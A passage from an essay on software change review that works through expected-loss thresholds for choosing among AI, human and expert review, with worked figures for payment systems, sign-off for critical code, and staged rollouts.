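A fixed value per change is too simple, though, because the loss of knowledge builds up. One unread edit makes little difference, but if nobody has read a component's changes for a year, engineers will take longer to repair it and reviewers will find fewer faults in it. The longer repairs raise *L* for every later change. An organisation could prevent this by having someone read a minimum share of each component's changes, whatever their risk scores.

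### Changes that could cause very large losses

If a fault in a payment system could cost $20 million, 400 times as much as the incident in the illustration, the thresholds are 400 times lower. Human review is then worth its cost when a change's risk is above 0.0015%, or about 1 in 68,000, and expert review when the risk is above 0.006%, or about 1 in 17,000.

A change with a 0.02% risk would rank among the safest at Meta, but landing it unchecked would cost an expected $4,000. AI review would reduce this to about $2,800 and expert review to $1,500, including the cost of the review.

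No realistic risk score could show that such a change is safe enough to skip expert review. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take about 50,000 similar changes without an incident to show that the risk is below 0.006%. An organisation is unlikely to have that many changes to its payment code, so it should choose the tier by what the code could damage. It can list the systems where a fault would be disastrous and require human sign-off for every change to them.

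A signature doesn't guarantee that anyone has read the code, so sign-off should supplement expert review and testing. Expected cost may understate the need for sign-off. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $50 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $50,000, but only the larger loss could bankrupt the company.

Most risk scores don't measure the size of the loss. The regression that Abreu and colleagues describe uses whether the code belongs to a critical service as an input, but it predicts only whether an incident will happen. Minor and disastrous incidents count the same in its training data.

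*CCCE* (2026) describes a code maintenance system whose score does account for consequences. The score is the sum of six weighted components, including how many other projects depend on the code and how important it is to the business. Adding the components limits the effect of each one. With equal weights, business importance contributes at most a sixth of the maximum score, so a small, well-tested change to a payment system could still get a low score. Multiplying the probability of a failure by the loss it would cause avoids this problem.

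The loss can also vary with time. Meta holds back more changes when usage is high, because more people would notice a fault, and at weekends, because fewer engineers are available to fix one.

An organisation can also reduce *L*. If a staged rollout exposes only 1% of customers before engineers notice a fault, the $20 million loss might fall to $200,000, and the threshold for human review would rise to about 0.15%. Staged rollouts work for faults that engineers can spot quickly and reverse, but they do much less for a change that could delete customer records or leak passwords. Rolling back the code doesn't undo that damage, so such a change should still need sign-off.
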